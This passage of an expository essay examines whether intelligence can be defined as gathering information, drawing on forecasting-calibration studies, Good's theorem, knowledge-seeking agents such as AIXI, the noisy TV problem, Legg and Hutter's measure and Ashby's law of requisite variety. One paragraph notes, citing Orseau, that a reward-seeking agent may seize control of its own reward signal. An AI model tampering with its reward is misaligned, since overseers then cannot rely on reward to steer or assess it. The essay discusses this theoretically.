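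The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they gave a 75% probability, for example, happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes corrected this afterwards with a simple rule that changed 75% to 90%, 90% to 100%, and so on. The rule required no new facts, and it reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and the true frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But it came from the same forecasts it corrected, so it might do less well on new ones.

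The study left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and those that used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. Including either set with neutral values raised the score only to between 0.09 and 0.10. A more serious problem is that the questions may have been easy. In their reply, Tetlock and Mellers note that 96% of the forecasts were for less than a year ahead, while many in Tetlock's earlier study were for five years ahead or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts were almost perfect, which suggests that many answers were fairly obvious. Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats all errors alike, so an analyst whose only mistake was to miss the Third World War would have an excellent score.

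Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied the question again in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, using 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score 2,013. They converted words such as "likely" in these forecasts into numbers. The analysts were again accurate and underconfident, and they did as well on the reports' most important judgements as on the rest. That counts against the idea that trivial forecasts had inflated the score, but it doesn't show how the analysts would do on harder questions.

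Evidence from the United States is less clear. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared analysts' reports with a prediction market, in which many people inside the agencies bet on the same events. The market was more accurate, but the reports rarely gave numbers, so the researchers had asked other analysts to read them and estimate which probabilities the writers had in mind. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, notes that these readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and suggests that their estimates may partly have reflected their own beliefs.

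### Bias, information and noise

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a forecaster knew too little or misjudged what she knew. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed a way to separate the two. They explain it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads.

A forecaster who knows nothing about two fair coin tosses should always put the chance of two heads at 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so her answers vary because she has information. If she sees neither toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, which is bias. If she mistakes a toss of an unrelated coin for the first toss, she will again say 50% or 0%, but her answers will have nothing to do with the result, which is noise. An analyst who takes Wohlstetter's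 irrelevant signals seriously adds the same kind of noise.

A single forecast can't show whether its error comes from bias or noise, so the model uses many. It imagines a hidden quantity, *Z\**, the sum of all the signals relevant to an event, past and future. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. The forecaster has her own reading of the signals, *Z*. The three parts are then:

bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z\**

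information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Information is measured here on a scale from 0 to 1, not in bits, and 1 means knowing everything relevant, including signals that do not exist yet.

The data came from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers made forecasts on hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to take a tutorial on probability and some to work in teams. They also picked the most accurate 2% each year, called them "superforecasters", and let them work together. Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known.

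The parts interact, so the credit each gets depends on the order in which the model changes them. The researchers averaged over all six orders. The table shows their results, converted into shares of the total improvement.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training teams | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 26% | 14% | 59% |
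| Putting trained people in teams | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams | 30% | 19% | 51% |
| Superforecasters and untrained individuals | 32% | 17% | 50% |

Noise has the largest share in every row. This surprised the researchers, since the organisers had designed the training to reduce bias and the teams partly to pool information. The last two rows describe how superforecasters differ from other forecasters, rather than the effect of a treatment, because the organisers chose superforecasters for their accuracy.

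These shares may overstate the importance of noise. The model counts any variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, so some of it may be systematic error that the model fails to capture. The Brier score also rewards people for not guessing. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who knows nothing and says 0% or 100% at random about an even-odds event. If she becomes perfectly informed and free of noise, the method attributes three-quarters of her improvement to noise reduction. But removing the noise alone would leave her saying 50% every time, which would improve her score without giving her listeners any information.

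In a pilot experiment, the researchers asked people to predict how computer programs would play a simple game. Some people watched extra rounds, while others watched rounds with random or one-sided errors, and the model correctly identified what the researchers had changed. *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2023) later applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, as theory predicts, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of information. Both tests support the model, but the people who invented it ran them.

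### Is it better to gather more or to err less?

The tournament seems to show that reducing error is worth more than gathering information, but this depends on what the client does with the forecasts. A client who knows a forecaster's habits can correct for them, just as the owner of the heavy scales can subtract two kilos. In the model, a forecaster with a known bias and known noise is as useful as an unbiased, noise-free one whose information equals

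information² / (information + noise).

The untrained individuals had an information level of 0.32 and a noise level of 1.02, which gives 0.08. The superforecasters had 0.60 and 0.28, which gives 0.41. The untrained individuals would have reached 0.17 if they had matched only the superforecasters' noise level, and 0.22 if they had matched only the information level. For a client who makes the correction, adding information helps slightly more than reducing noise, and doing both helps far more than doing either alone.

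The tournament also can't show how much secret information helps. Its forecasters relied mainly on public news, so none of them could gain the kind of advantage that the codebreakers had before Midway. Agencies do have secret information, but it can omit what matters or mislead them. Rereading the diplomatic messages carefully would not have revealed the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, because the messages did not contain it. Before the Iraq war, more photographs and more reports from Curveball strengthened a false belief.

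An agency could find out which problem it has by recording its forecasts and checking them against events. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations don't do this, so they don't know how accurate they are or in which direction they tend to err.

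## Can intelligence be defined as gathering information?

Defining intelligence as gathering information works better if we measure how well a system gathers information rather than how many bits it stores, since a telephone book stores enough to count as fairly intelligent. A system is then more intelligent the more it can reduce its uncertainty about unfamiliar surroundings with a given number of observations. To do this well, it must choose what to observe and revise its beliefs correctly afterwards.

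### Lindley's measure and Good's theorem

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, the British statistician Dennis Lindley (1956) proposed comparing experiments by how much the experimenter can expect to learn. His measure is the mutual information between the experiment's result and the unknown quantity under study. Lindley had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

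In the game with a prize in one of eight boxes, the question "Is it in the first four?" yields 1 bit on this measure. "Is it in box one?" yields only about 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably be no, which leaves seven boxes. If the informant is right 90% of the time, the first question yields 0.53 bits, almost as much as the second yields when the informant is always right. Most people would call choosing good questions intelligent.

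Gathering information also helps with almost any other goal. In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. The horse's chance of winning given only its jockey may differ from its chance given everything known about the race, and they may both be calculated correctly. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good answered by proving that free evidence can't lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes how Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and how the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931.

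In an example from Hosiasson's paper, with numbers added here, a photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. She will gain 100 if she goes and the weather is fine, lose 60 if she goes and it rains, and gain nothing if she stays at home. If fine weather and rain are equally likely, going is worth 20 on average (half of 100 minus half of 60), so she should go.

Suppose she can first read a free forecast that is right 90% of the time. After a forecast of fine weather, going is worth 84 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60). After a forecast of rain, going is worth −44, so she should stay at home for 0. Each forecast comes half the time, so reading it first is worth 42 on average, 22 more than deciding without it. The whole gain comes from staying at home when the forecast is rain, because if she went regardless, she would average 84 and −44 and be back at 20.

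The general proof uses the same step. For every possible result, she can do at least as well by choosing the best act for that result as by keeping to the act she would have chosen anyway. With *k* for the results and *j* for the acts:

Σₖ P(*k*) × maxⱼ EU(*j* given *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(*k*) × EU(*j* given *k*)

P(*k*) is the probability of result *k*, and EU(*j* given *k*) is the expected utility of act *j* after that result. On the left she chooses an act after each result and then averages, while on the right she chooses one act for all results. The two sides are equal if the same act is best after every result.

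The table shows how the value of the forecast depends on its accuracy.

| How often the forecast is right | Bits about the weather | Value to the photographer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 22 |
| 100% | 1 | 30 |

At 60%, the forecast contains some information but has no value, because she should go even if it predicts rain. A source can also supply more information and be less useful. A guidebook that tells her which of sixteen equally likely architects built the town hall supplies 4 bits, but they don't help her decide whether to go.

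Good's theorem concerns averages, so evidence may still mislead in a particular case. On about one Sunday in twenty, the photographer will stay home in fine weather because of the 90% forecast. The theorem also applies only to people who revise their probabilities correctly and act on them. The analysts who took Curveball's many reports as separate confirmations did not revise theirs correctly.

Even an ideal reasoner is sometimes better off without more information, and Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives four examples. In the simplest, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she reads a plot summary first, she will learn who the villain is and prefer the biography, so she is better off not reading the summary. The other three involve somebody who predicts the chooser's behaviour. In one, a psychologist puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes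 she predicts a player will take, so the player can expect a dollar just by choosing. A friend who has seen the boxes offers him a note saying which one holds the dollar, but the note is only 90% reliable. If the player judges acts by what they cause, he will follow the note once he has read it, and his expected winnings will fall to 90 cents.

Imprecise beliefs cause a different problem. Someone may put the chance of rain between 30% and 60% without settling on a single figure. Bradley and Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) that Good's theorem fails for such people under the plausible existing theories of how they should make decisions. The theorem does extend to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the sky through a dirty window, as Graves showed in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989).

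Most everyday choices involve neither spoiled novels nor expert predictors, so the theorem is good evidence that gathering information is useful. It is weaker support for defining intelligence as the capacity to gather information. An ideal reasoner already draws every correct conclusion from her evidence, and that ability is a large part of what a definition of intelligence should explain.

### Agents that seek knowledge

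In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau proposed a new model of intelligence, a theoretical agent whose only goal is to gather information. Marcus Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, AIXI, which seeks reward, helps explain how it works.

AIXI begins with a list of all the environments that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. After each observation, it raises the weights of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this, so AIXI is a standard for comparison rather than a design.

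Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that knowledge-seeking agents differ from such a reward-seeker only in what they maximise. There are two main kinds. An entropy-seeking agent gets more utility from an observation the less likely it thought the observation was:

utility = −log₂ (probability the agent gave to the observation)

An information-seeking agent is rewarded for changes in its own weights:

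utility = entropy of the weights before the observation − entropy afterwards

In a room with a lever that always pays one coin and a closed door that may lead to a better lever, a reward-seeker with only a few pulls left would stay at the first lever. A knowledge-seeker would open the door at once, because it already knows what the lever does. After seeing what was behind the door, it would have no use for either lever.

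In an interview that Luke Muehlhauser published as *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau claimed two advantages for knowledge-seeking agents. Reward-seekers must choose between using what they know and exploring for something better, whereas exploring is a knowledge-seeker's whole task. Knowledge is also harder to fake than reward. A reward-seeker may take control of its own reward signal, much as rats will press a lever that stimulates their brains' reward circuits. A knowledge-seeker gains nothing by feeding itself observations, since it already knows what they will be.

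Orseau also distinguishes seeking knowledge from trying to predict accurately. An agent that wanted only accurate predictions could lock itself in a dark room, where it could predict darkness and always be right. His agent would place no value on the room, because there is nothing there to learn.

Leike and Hutter summarise what has been proved about these agents in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). In any computable environment without randomness, both kinds are "strongly asymptotically optimal", which means that the information they can expect to gain gets ever closer to the most possible. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward, because it sometimes explores too little. If it starts almost certain that the squares around it are traps, it may never step on one and so never learn that they are safe.

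### The noisy TV problem

The two kinds of knowledge-seeker respond differently to randomness. Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent, an entropy-seeker, "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". The agent gets high utility from each new pattern of static because the pattern is improbable, but it learns nothing about the world.

The problem is easier to see if we divide the entropy of an observation into two parts:

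information about the world = entropy of the observation − entropy from noise

The last term is the noise, meaning the entropy the observation would still have if the agent knew which environment it was in. The 90% informant's answer, for example, has 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.47 bits are noise. An entropy-seeker maximises the total, while an information-seeker maximises the total minus the noise. Without randomness there is no noise, so the two agents maximise the same quantity, as Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

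Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 random patterns every second, and a closed drawer is equally likely to contain a key or be empty. Each pattern has 10 bits of entropy, all of it noise. Opening the drawer provides 1 bit, and only once. An entropy-seeker will watch the screen for as long as it runs, while an information-seeker that knows the patterns are random will open the drawer. If it doesn't know this, it may watch the screen for a while in case there is a rule to discover, but its interest will fade as that becomes less likely.

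Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent works in all computable environments, including random ones. It does not mistake noise for information, and it avoids inescapable traps. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

Practical AI systems can't keep a list of every possible environment, so many early "curious" systems used a cruder rule that rewarded them whenever they predicted the next observation badly. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested such systems in a virtual maze. When they added a television that a system could switch to a new random picture, the systems learned the way to the goal much more slowly. This became known as the noisy TV problem.

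In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber had already suggested rewarding the system for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Predictions of static never improve, so the system soon stops being rewarded for watching it. Another remedy is to train several neural networks on the same experience and send the system where they disagree. After enough static, the networks all predict the same average grey, so they no longer disagree. A third is to ignore whatever the system's actions can't affect, but this fails if the system can change the channel with a remote control. These remedies only approximate the information-seeking agent, so the proofs about that agent don't apply to them. Still, the noisy TV is a counterexample only to the definition of intelligence as a search for surprise.

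### Legg and Hutter's formula

How much information a system gathers also depends on its goal, not just its intelligence. AIXI and the information-seeking agent reason in the same way, so it would be odd to call AIXI less intelligent just because it has a different goal. We would have to ask instead how much information a system could gather if that were its goal.

Legg and Hutter avoid favouring any one goal. Their measure, universal intelligence, makes "success in a wide range of environments" precise:

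Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, which may be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
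| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit |

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, which rewards agents for preferring simple explanations. They argue that IQ tests do the same. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, test-takers should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the numbers and gives 58.

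Information doesn't appear in the formula, but gathering it usually raises V. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per turn and stays with it. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 per turn, and then finds a reward of 1.0. After 100 turns, the first has 90 and the second only 36. The second catches up at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns it leads by 936 to 900. Whether exploring gives the higher total depends on how long the rewards continue. In the formula, this depends on how each environment spreads its limited total reward over time.

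Their comparison between the chess computer Deep Blue and a very simple learner also illustrates the role of exploration. The learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, which is a primitive way of gathering information. Deep Blue would easily beat it at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. The learner does a little better than chance almost everywhere, so it has the higher universal intelligence.

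In some environments, gathering information does not increase an agent's reward. Legg and Hutter describe one that is full of complex patterns but always gives the maximum reward. An agent that studied the patterns for years would score no higher than one that did nothing.

AIXI has, by construction, the highest possible universal intelligence. It can have the highest score and still explore too little in some environments because the score is an average over all of them. Cohen et al., in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent that seeks information as a means to reward. It explores more often the more it expects to reduce its uncertainty. Its expected reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including random ones, if it plans only a limited distance ahead.

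The measure has serious weaknesses. No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter play this down because switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But a difference of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so which of two agents scores higher may depend on an arbitrary choice of language. A definition based on information gain would have the same problem, since it also needs starting weights for the possible environments.

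### Recorders and chess players

A camera that films a street all day may store a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. A shopkeeper who watches the same street remembers far less, yet only she understands what is happening. If gathering information means having high mutual information with one's surroundings, the camera gathers far more than she does.

The better version of the proposal excludes the camera, which neither chooses what to observe nor revises any beliefs. We could add a program that estimates whether each parking space is free, and a motor that turns the camera towards the space whose estimate is least certain. This camera would gather information in Lindley's sense, and it may have a tiny amount of intelligence. It still couldn't predict where drivers would park if the council closed the road, though the shopkeeper probably could. The agent that Orseau and colleagues describe could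 learn to answer such questions, but it differs from the camera mostly in inference, meaning what it concludes from the information it has.

Chess is a harder case for the definition, because both players can see the whole board and know all the rules. The rules and the position determine which moves are best against perfect play, so an ideal reasoner would gain 0 bits of information from being told the best move. A human player doesn't know what her opponent will do, but that is rarely her main difficulty. Even if she knew he would play perfectly, she would still have to work out what perfect play is.

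Aslanides makes the same point on his website about AIXI and its relatives. With infinite computing power, chess and Go would be trivial, because a program could follow every possible line of play to the end. Real players can't do this, so they differ widely in strength even though they have the same information about the position. A chess program also generally plays better when it has more time to compute, even though it receives no new information.

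Arithmetic is similar. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, and the number alone is enough information to find them, but most people would need a few minutes to work out that they are 89 and 97. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no known method would find the primes in a reasonable time on existing computers.

Limited computation also affects how agents gather information. Aslanides and colleagues tested their agents in small worlds made of square tiles. A 6 × 6 world in which each tile is either empty or a wall has at most 36 bits of entropy, the same as 36 coin tosses. But an agent that keeps a separate weight for each possible layout needs about 70 billion of them. The researchers could not store that many, so they gave their agents simplified models of the world. An agent may therefore be unable to make full use of even 36 bits.

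One could reply that thinking also gathers information. A chess player who calculates ten moves ahead is uncertain about what she will find, much like an experimenter waiting for a result. Good later used computer chess to discuss "dynamic probabilities", which change through thought alone. This is a reasonable way to describe limited reasoners, but it uses "information" in a different sense from Shannon's, because the player's conclusions were already implicit in what she knew. If every useful thought counts as gathering information, the definition excludes almost nothing that anyone would call intelligence, and a limit on what a system can observe need not limit its intelligence to the same extent.

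### Should only relevant information count?

Another reply is to count only information relevant to a goal. This excludes random static and telephone books, and we can measure relevance by the value of information. For the photographer, the guidebook's 4 bits are worth nothing and the forecast's 0.53 bits are worth 22.

However, the value of information depends on who receives it. To an ideal reasoner, a card showing a winning chess position is worth a won game. If we valued information by its worth to her, a camera that photographed chess boards would be gathering very valuable information, and the objection about recorders would return. If we instead value information by its worth to the system that gathered it, the camera has gathered nothing of value, because it can't do anything with the position. But then we are measuring how much a system's observations help it achieve its goals. This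 defines intelligence as success, and does so narrowly, since it leaves out success that comes from better thinking.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as success can avoid giving too much credit to luck without mentioning information. They discuss a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty ten-dollar notes, one at a time. She gets each note if she says yes and loses it if she says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes every time. Unknown to her, the questioner will shoot her if she says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Judged by information gathered, the first player did better although she died. Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict because they judge agents on their expected success over many environments, most of which reward noticing simple patterns.

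Lindley's measure suggests a compromise in which information is relevant to a question instead of a goal. A geologist who wants to know the age of a rock can count only the bits about its age, whether or not she will ever use the answer. We could then call a system intelligent if it can find the correct answers to many different questions. This definition is sensible, because a machine that did nothing but answer every question correctly would surely count as intelligent.

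But finding correct answers is itself a goal, and someone would have to decide how much each question counts, just as Legg and Hutter had to weight their environments. This definition therefore still measures success at achieving goals, but only goals of one kind. Some of the questions, such as which move wins a chess game or which primes multiply to 8,633, require no new observations, so a system could become more intelligent by this definition without gathering any more information about the world.

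## How much can a system achieve with a given amount of information?

Information theory sets limits on what any system can achieve with a given number of bits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby was one of the first people to connect such limits with intelligence. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he treated intelligence as a "power of appropriate selection".

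### Intelligence as selection

Ashby pointed out that producing correct answers is easy if one also produces all the wrong ones. A child who doodles 13 symbols, each from a set of 50, may write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. There are about 2⁷³ such strings, so selecting this one takes about 73 bits of information. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, if we read each turn to the left or right as a binary symbol. This doesn't show mathematical ability, because the air produces false equations just as readily. A child who learns mathematics becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, because she stops writing the false ones.

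The size of a selection depends on the number of alternatives. In Ashby's example, a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection. Ashby concluded that people can amplify selection much as engines amplify muscle power, and so can build machines more intelligent than themselves. He wrote that an amplifier as strong as an engine would give a person an IQ of a million, but IQ scores can't be multiplied in this way.

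The extra bits come from the directory and from what the man already knew about plumbers, not from the secretary. A telephone book may be useless for predicting an attack but still give someone with a burst pipe what they need.

Some ways of searching also get far more information from each test than others. Suppose a machine has a thousand dials with a hundred positions each, and only one combination works. Writing down that combination takes about 6,644 bits. If each test shows only whether all the dials are right, the answer will almost always be no, and trying every combination at one per second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. If the tester can check each dial separately, 100,000 tests are enough, which would take a little over a day.

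### The law of requisite variety

In the same year, Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* set out a limit on selection, using a simple game. An opponent picks a row of the table below. The player sees the row and then picks a column. She wins if the square where the row and column meet contains an A.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | B | A | C |
| Row 2 | A | C | B |
| Row 3 | C | B | A |

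With all three columns, she always wins. If she can use only the left column, her opponent decides which of the three letters results. With the left and middle columns, she can get an A in rows 1 and 2 but not in row 3, so at least two results remain possible. No column contains the same letter twice, so she needs a different move for each row to get the same result every time.

In general, for tables of this kind:

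number of possible results ≥ number of rows ÷ number of columns

Taking logarithms expresses this in bits. The variety of the results is at least the variety of the opponent's moves minus the variety of the player's. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety.

Having three columns to choose from doesn't help a player who doesn't know which row her opponent chose. If she can't see the move and a friend sends her a single yes-or-no signal about it, she can make at most two different responses, as if she had only two columns. To win every time, she has to distinguish three rows, which takes about 1.58 bits if they are equally likely. Ashby therefore held that a regulator (anything that keeps results steady despite disturbances) can't regulate more than it can communicate.

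If a column contains the same letter more than once, some of the variety disappears without any skilled play. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this buffering and subtracts it separately. For example, thick walls even out much of the daily change in temperature, so the thermostat has less to correct.

In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions. Each can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, which makes ten million in total. The general gets his information from ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter. That makes 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what he would need to counter every possible manoeuvre. His orders limit him further, since he can dictate only 360,000 bits a day. A cleverer general with the same signallers would face the same limits. But many manoeuvres make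 no difference to the battle, and officers on the spot can deal with others without asking him.

Ashby noticed that his law closely matches one of Shannon's theorems, which is about using a second channel to correct errors in the first. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem* quotes a version in which the second channel's capacity must at least equal the uncertainty that remains after the first message. With that much capacity and a suitable code, the second channel can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors.

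When the informant who is right 90% of the time answers a yes-or-no question with even odds, 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. An observer who knows which answers are wrong could correct a long series of them by sending about 469 bits per 1,000 answers. The informant's answers supply the other 531 bits. In Ashby's terms, the informant's mistakes are the disturbances and the observer is the regulator.

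### What feedback can achieve

Ashby's law counts possibilities. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a more general limit using entropy and mutual information. They distinguished two ways of controlling a system. A blind controller acts in the same way whatever state the system is in, like a hand brake. A feedback controller observes the system first and then chooses what to do. Their result is:

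entropy removed with feedback ≤ the most that blind action can remove + mutual information between controller and system

Touchette and Lloyd later gave a three-step proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). First, observing the system reduces the controller's uncertainty, on average, by the mutual information. Second, after any particular observation, the controller takes one particular action. It then acts like a blind controller facing a narrower range of possibilities, so it can remove no more entropy than the best blind action could remove from any starting point. Third, someone who doesn't know what the controller observed is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does. The system's entropy therefore can't fall by more than the mutual information plus the most that a blind action could remove.

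Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller has to turn it off but can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly achieves nothing, because the odds remain even. With a perfect sensor, the controller can always turn the switch off, which removes 1 bit of uncertainty about its position. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, it gets the switch off 90% of the time and removes 0.53 bits, exactly the information the sensor supplies. A reset button that turns the switch off from either position would remove the whole bit without a sensor.

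The limit is the most a controller can achieve, and one that uses its information badly may do much worse. If the switch is on only one time in a hundred, the same sensor supplies an average of 0.025 bits. A controller that kept acting on the sensor's readings would leave the switch off 90% of the time, compared with 99% if it did nothing.

The same paper analyses a less extreme case. For example, a boat might typically drift 10 metres off course and have a position reading that is also typically wrong by 10 metres, with both errors following independent bell curves. If the helmsman corrects for the whole reading, she cancels the drift but adds the reading's error, so the boat is still typically 10 metres off course. If she corrects for half of it, the typical error falls to about 7 metres. This removes half a bit of uncertainty, which is all the information in the reading. She can make this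 improvement with the same instrument, but no other use of the reading would reduce the typical error further.

The limit also applies to finding things out. Locating the prize among the eight boxes takes 3 bits. If the informant's mistakes are independent, each answer supplies at most 0.53 bits, so the player needs at least six answers (3/0.53 is about 5.7), however able the player is.

Six answers are necessary, but they don't guarantee certainty. Someone who asks each of the three original questions twice will still open the right box only 73% of the time, because she has to guess whenever two answers disagree. A better player could ask six different questions, namely whether the prize is in each of these groups of boxes:

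| Question | Boxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 6, 8 |
| 6 | 1, 4, 5, 8 |

The answers overlap so that she can identify and correct any single mistake. She will find the prize 89% of the time. More questions would raise this rate, but no finite number would take it to 100%.

Repeated reports don't always add information. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) describes how, in a series of observations, only information that earlier observations did not supply reduces a system's entropy. The hundred reports from Curveball did not keep adding new information in this way.

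### Why thinking adds no information

A good analyst often learns more from a report than a poor one does. She can't, however, learn more about the world than the report contains. This is the data-processing inequality:

information in the conclusion about the world ≤ information in the report about the world

Analyzing a report cannot add information about the world when the conclusion depends on the world only through that report. An answer from the informant carries 0.53 bits, and summarizing it, translating it or studying it for a month can preserve those bits or lose some of them. If the analyst also uses a map or a second informant, what she learns from them counts as part of the information she received.

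Analysis can still be valuable. Suppose a spy intercepts a telegram that says "yes" or "no" about whether an army will attack, and the sender used a random key to decide whether to reverse the answer. Another spy steals the key. If an attack is as likely as not, the telegram and the key each carry 0 bits about it on their own, but together they carry 1 bit. An analyst who combines them adds no information in Shannon's sense, but without her the government knows no more about the attack than it did before.

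The inequality also doesn't measure the work it takes to reach a conclusion. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 adds 0 bits of information but still takes effort. People who haven't drawn every conclusion from their evidence can therefore improve a great deal without new observations. Once they have drawn them all, only new observations will help.

### Kelly's bettor

In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a case in which bits translate directly into money. A bettor can stake any share of her capital on a series of even-odds events. She doubles her stake if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. Without inside information, she can't expect her capital to grow. With a tip that is right 90% of the time, how fast it grows depends on how much she stakes:

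| Share of capital staked each time | Average doublings per bet | Value of £1 after 18 wins and 2 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | £17 |
| 40% | 0.36 | £154 |
| 60% | 0.48 | £756 |
| 80% | 0.53 | £1,574 |
| 99% | 0.23 | £24 |
| 100% | Eventual ruin | £0 |

The best stake is 80%, which gives a growth rate of 0.53 doublings per bet, the same as the number of bits in the tip. Kelly proved that when the odds are fair, the highest long-run growth rate that side information makes possible equals the mutual information between the tip and the result. The table shows several staking systems that do much worse.

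The bettor may have aims besides fast growth. Betting everything each time would give her a higher average return, because a few lucky bettors would become immensely rich. But nearly everyone who tried it would end up with nothing.

A 60% tip is useful to the bettor because she can respond with a small stake, whereas a 60% forecast had no value for the photographer. Each tip contains only 0.03 bits, but 1,000 of them would typically multiply her money about half a billion times, provided others kept accepting her bets. A little information at a time can therefore have very large effects when someone can use it repeatedly and reinvest the gains.

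### The cost of keeping a system steady

The limit on feedback above covers one observation followed by one action, but many tasks never end. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd considered chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller needs at least 1 bit of information per step just to stop it from growing.

*Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to systems subject to continual random disturbance. It proves that information must flow from the system to the controller's actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise if control stopped at that moment. This is because entropy stays constant in a steady state, so control must remove it as fast as disturbances add it. The proof relies partly on the data-processing inequality.

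Their simplest example is a single bit that flips at random. Imagine a switch that changes position by itself, on average once a second, and a controller that tries to keep it off. If *f* is the fraction of time it is off, the controller needs at least

(2*f* − 1) × log₂(*f* / (1 − *f*)) bits per second.

The table applies this formula, and the last column divides the result by the informant's 0.53 bits per answer.

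| Time in the right position | Bits needed per second, at least | Answers needed per second, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 18.7 |

Perfect control would need an infinite rate of information, but the rate needed rises slowly as control improves. Reducing the time in the wrong position from 1% to 0.1% takes only about 50% more information.

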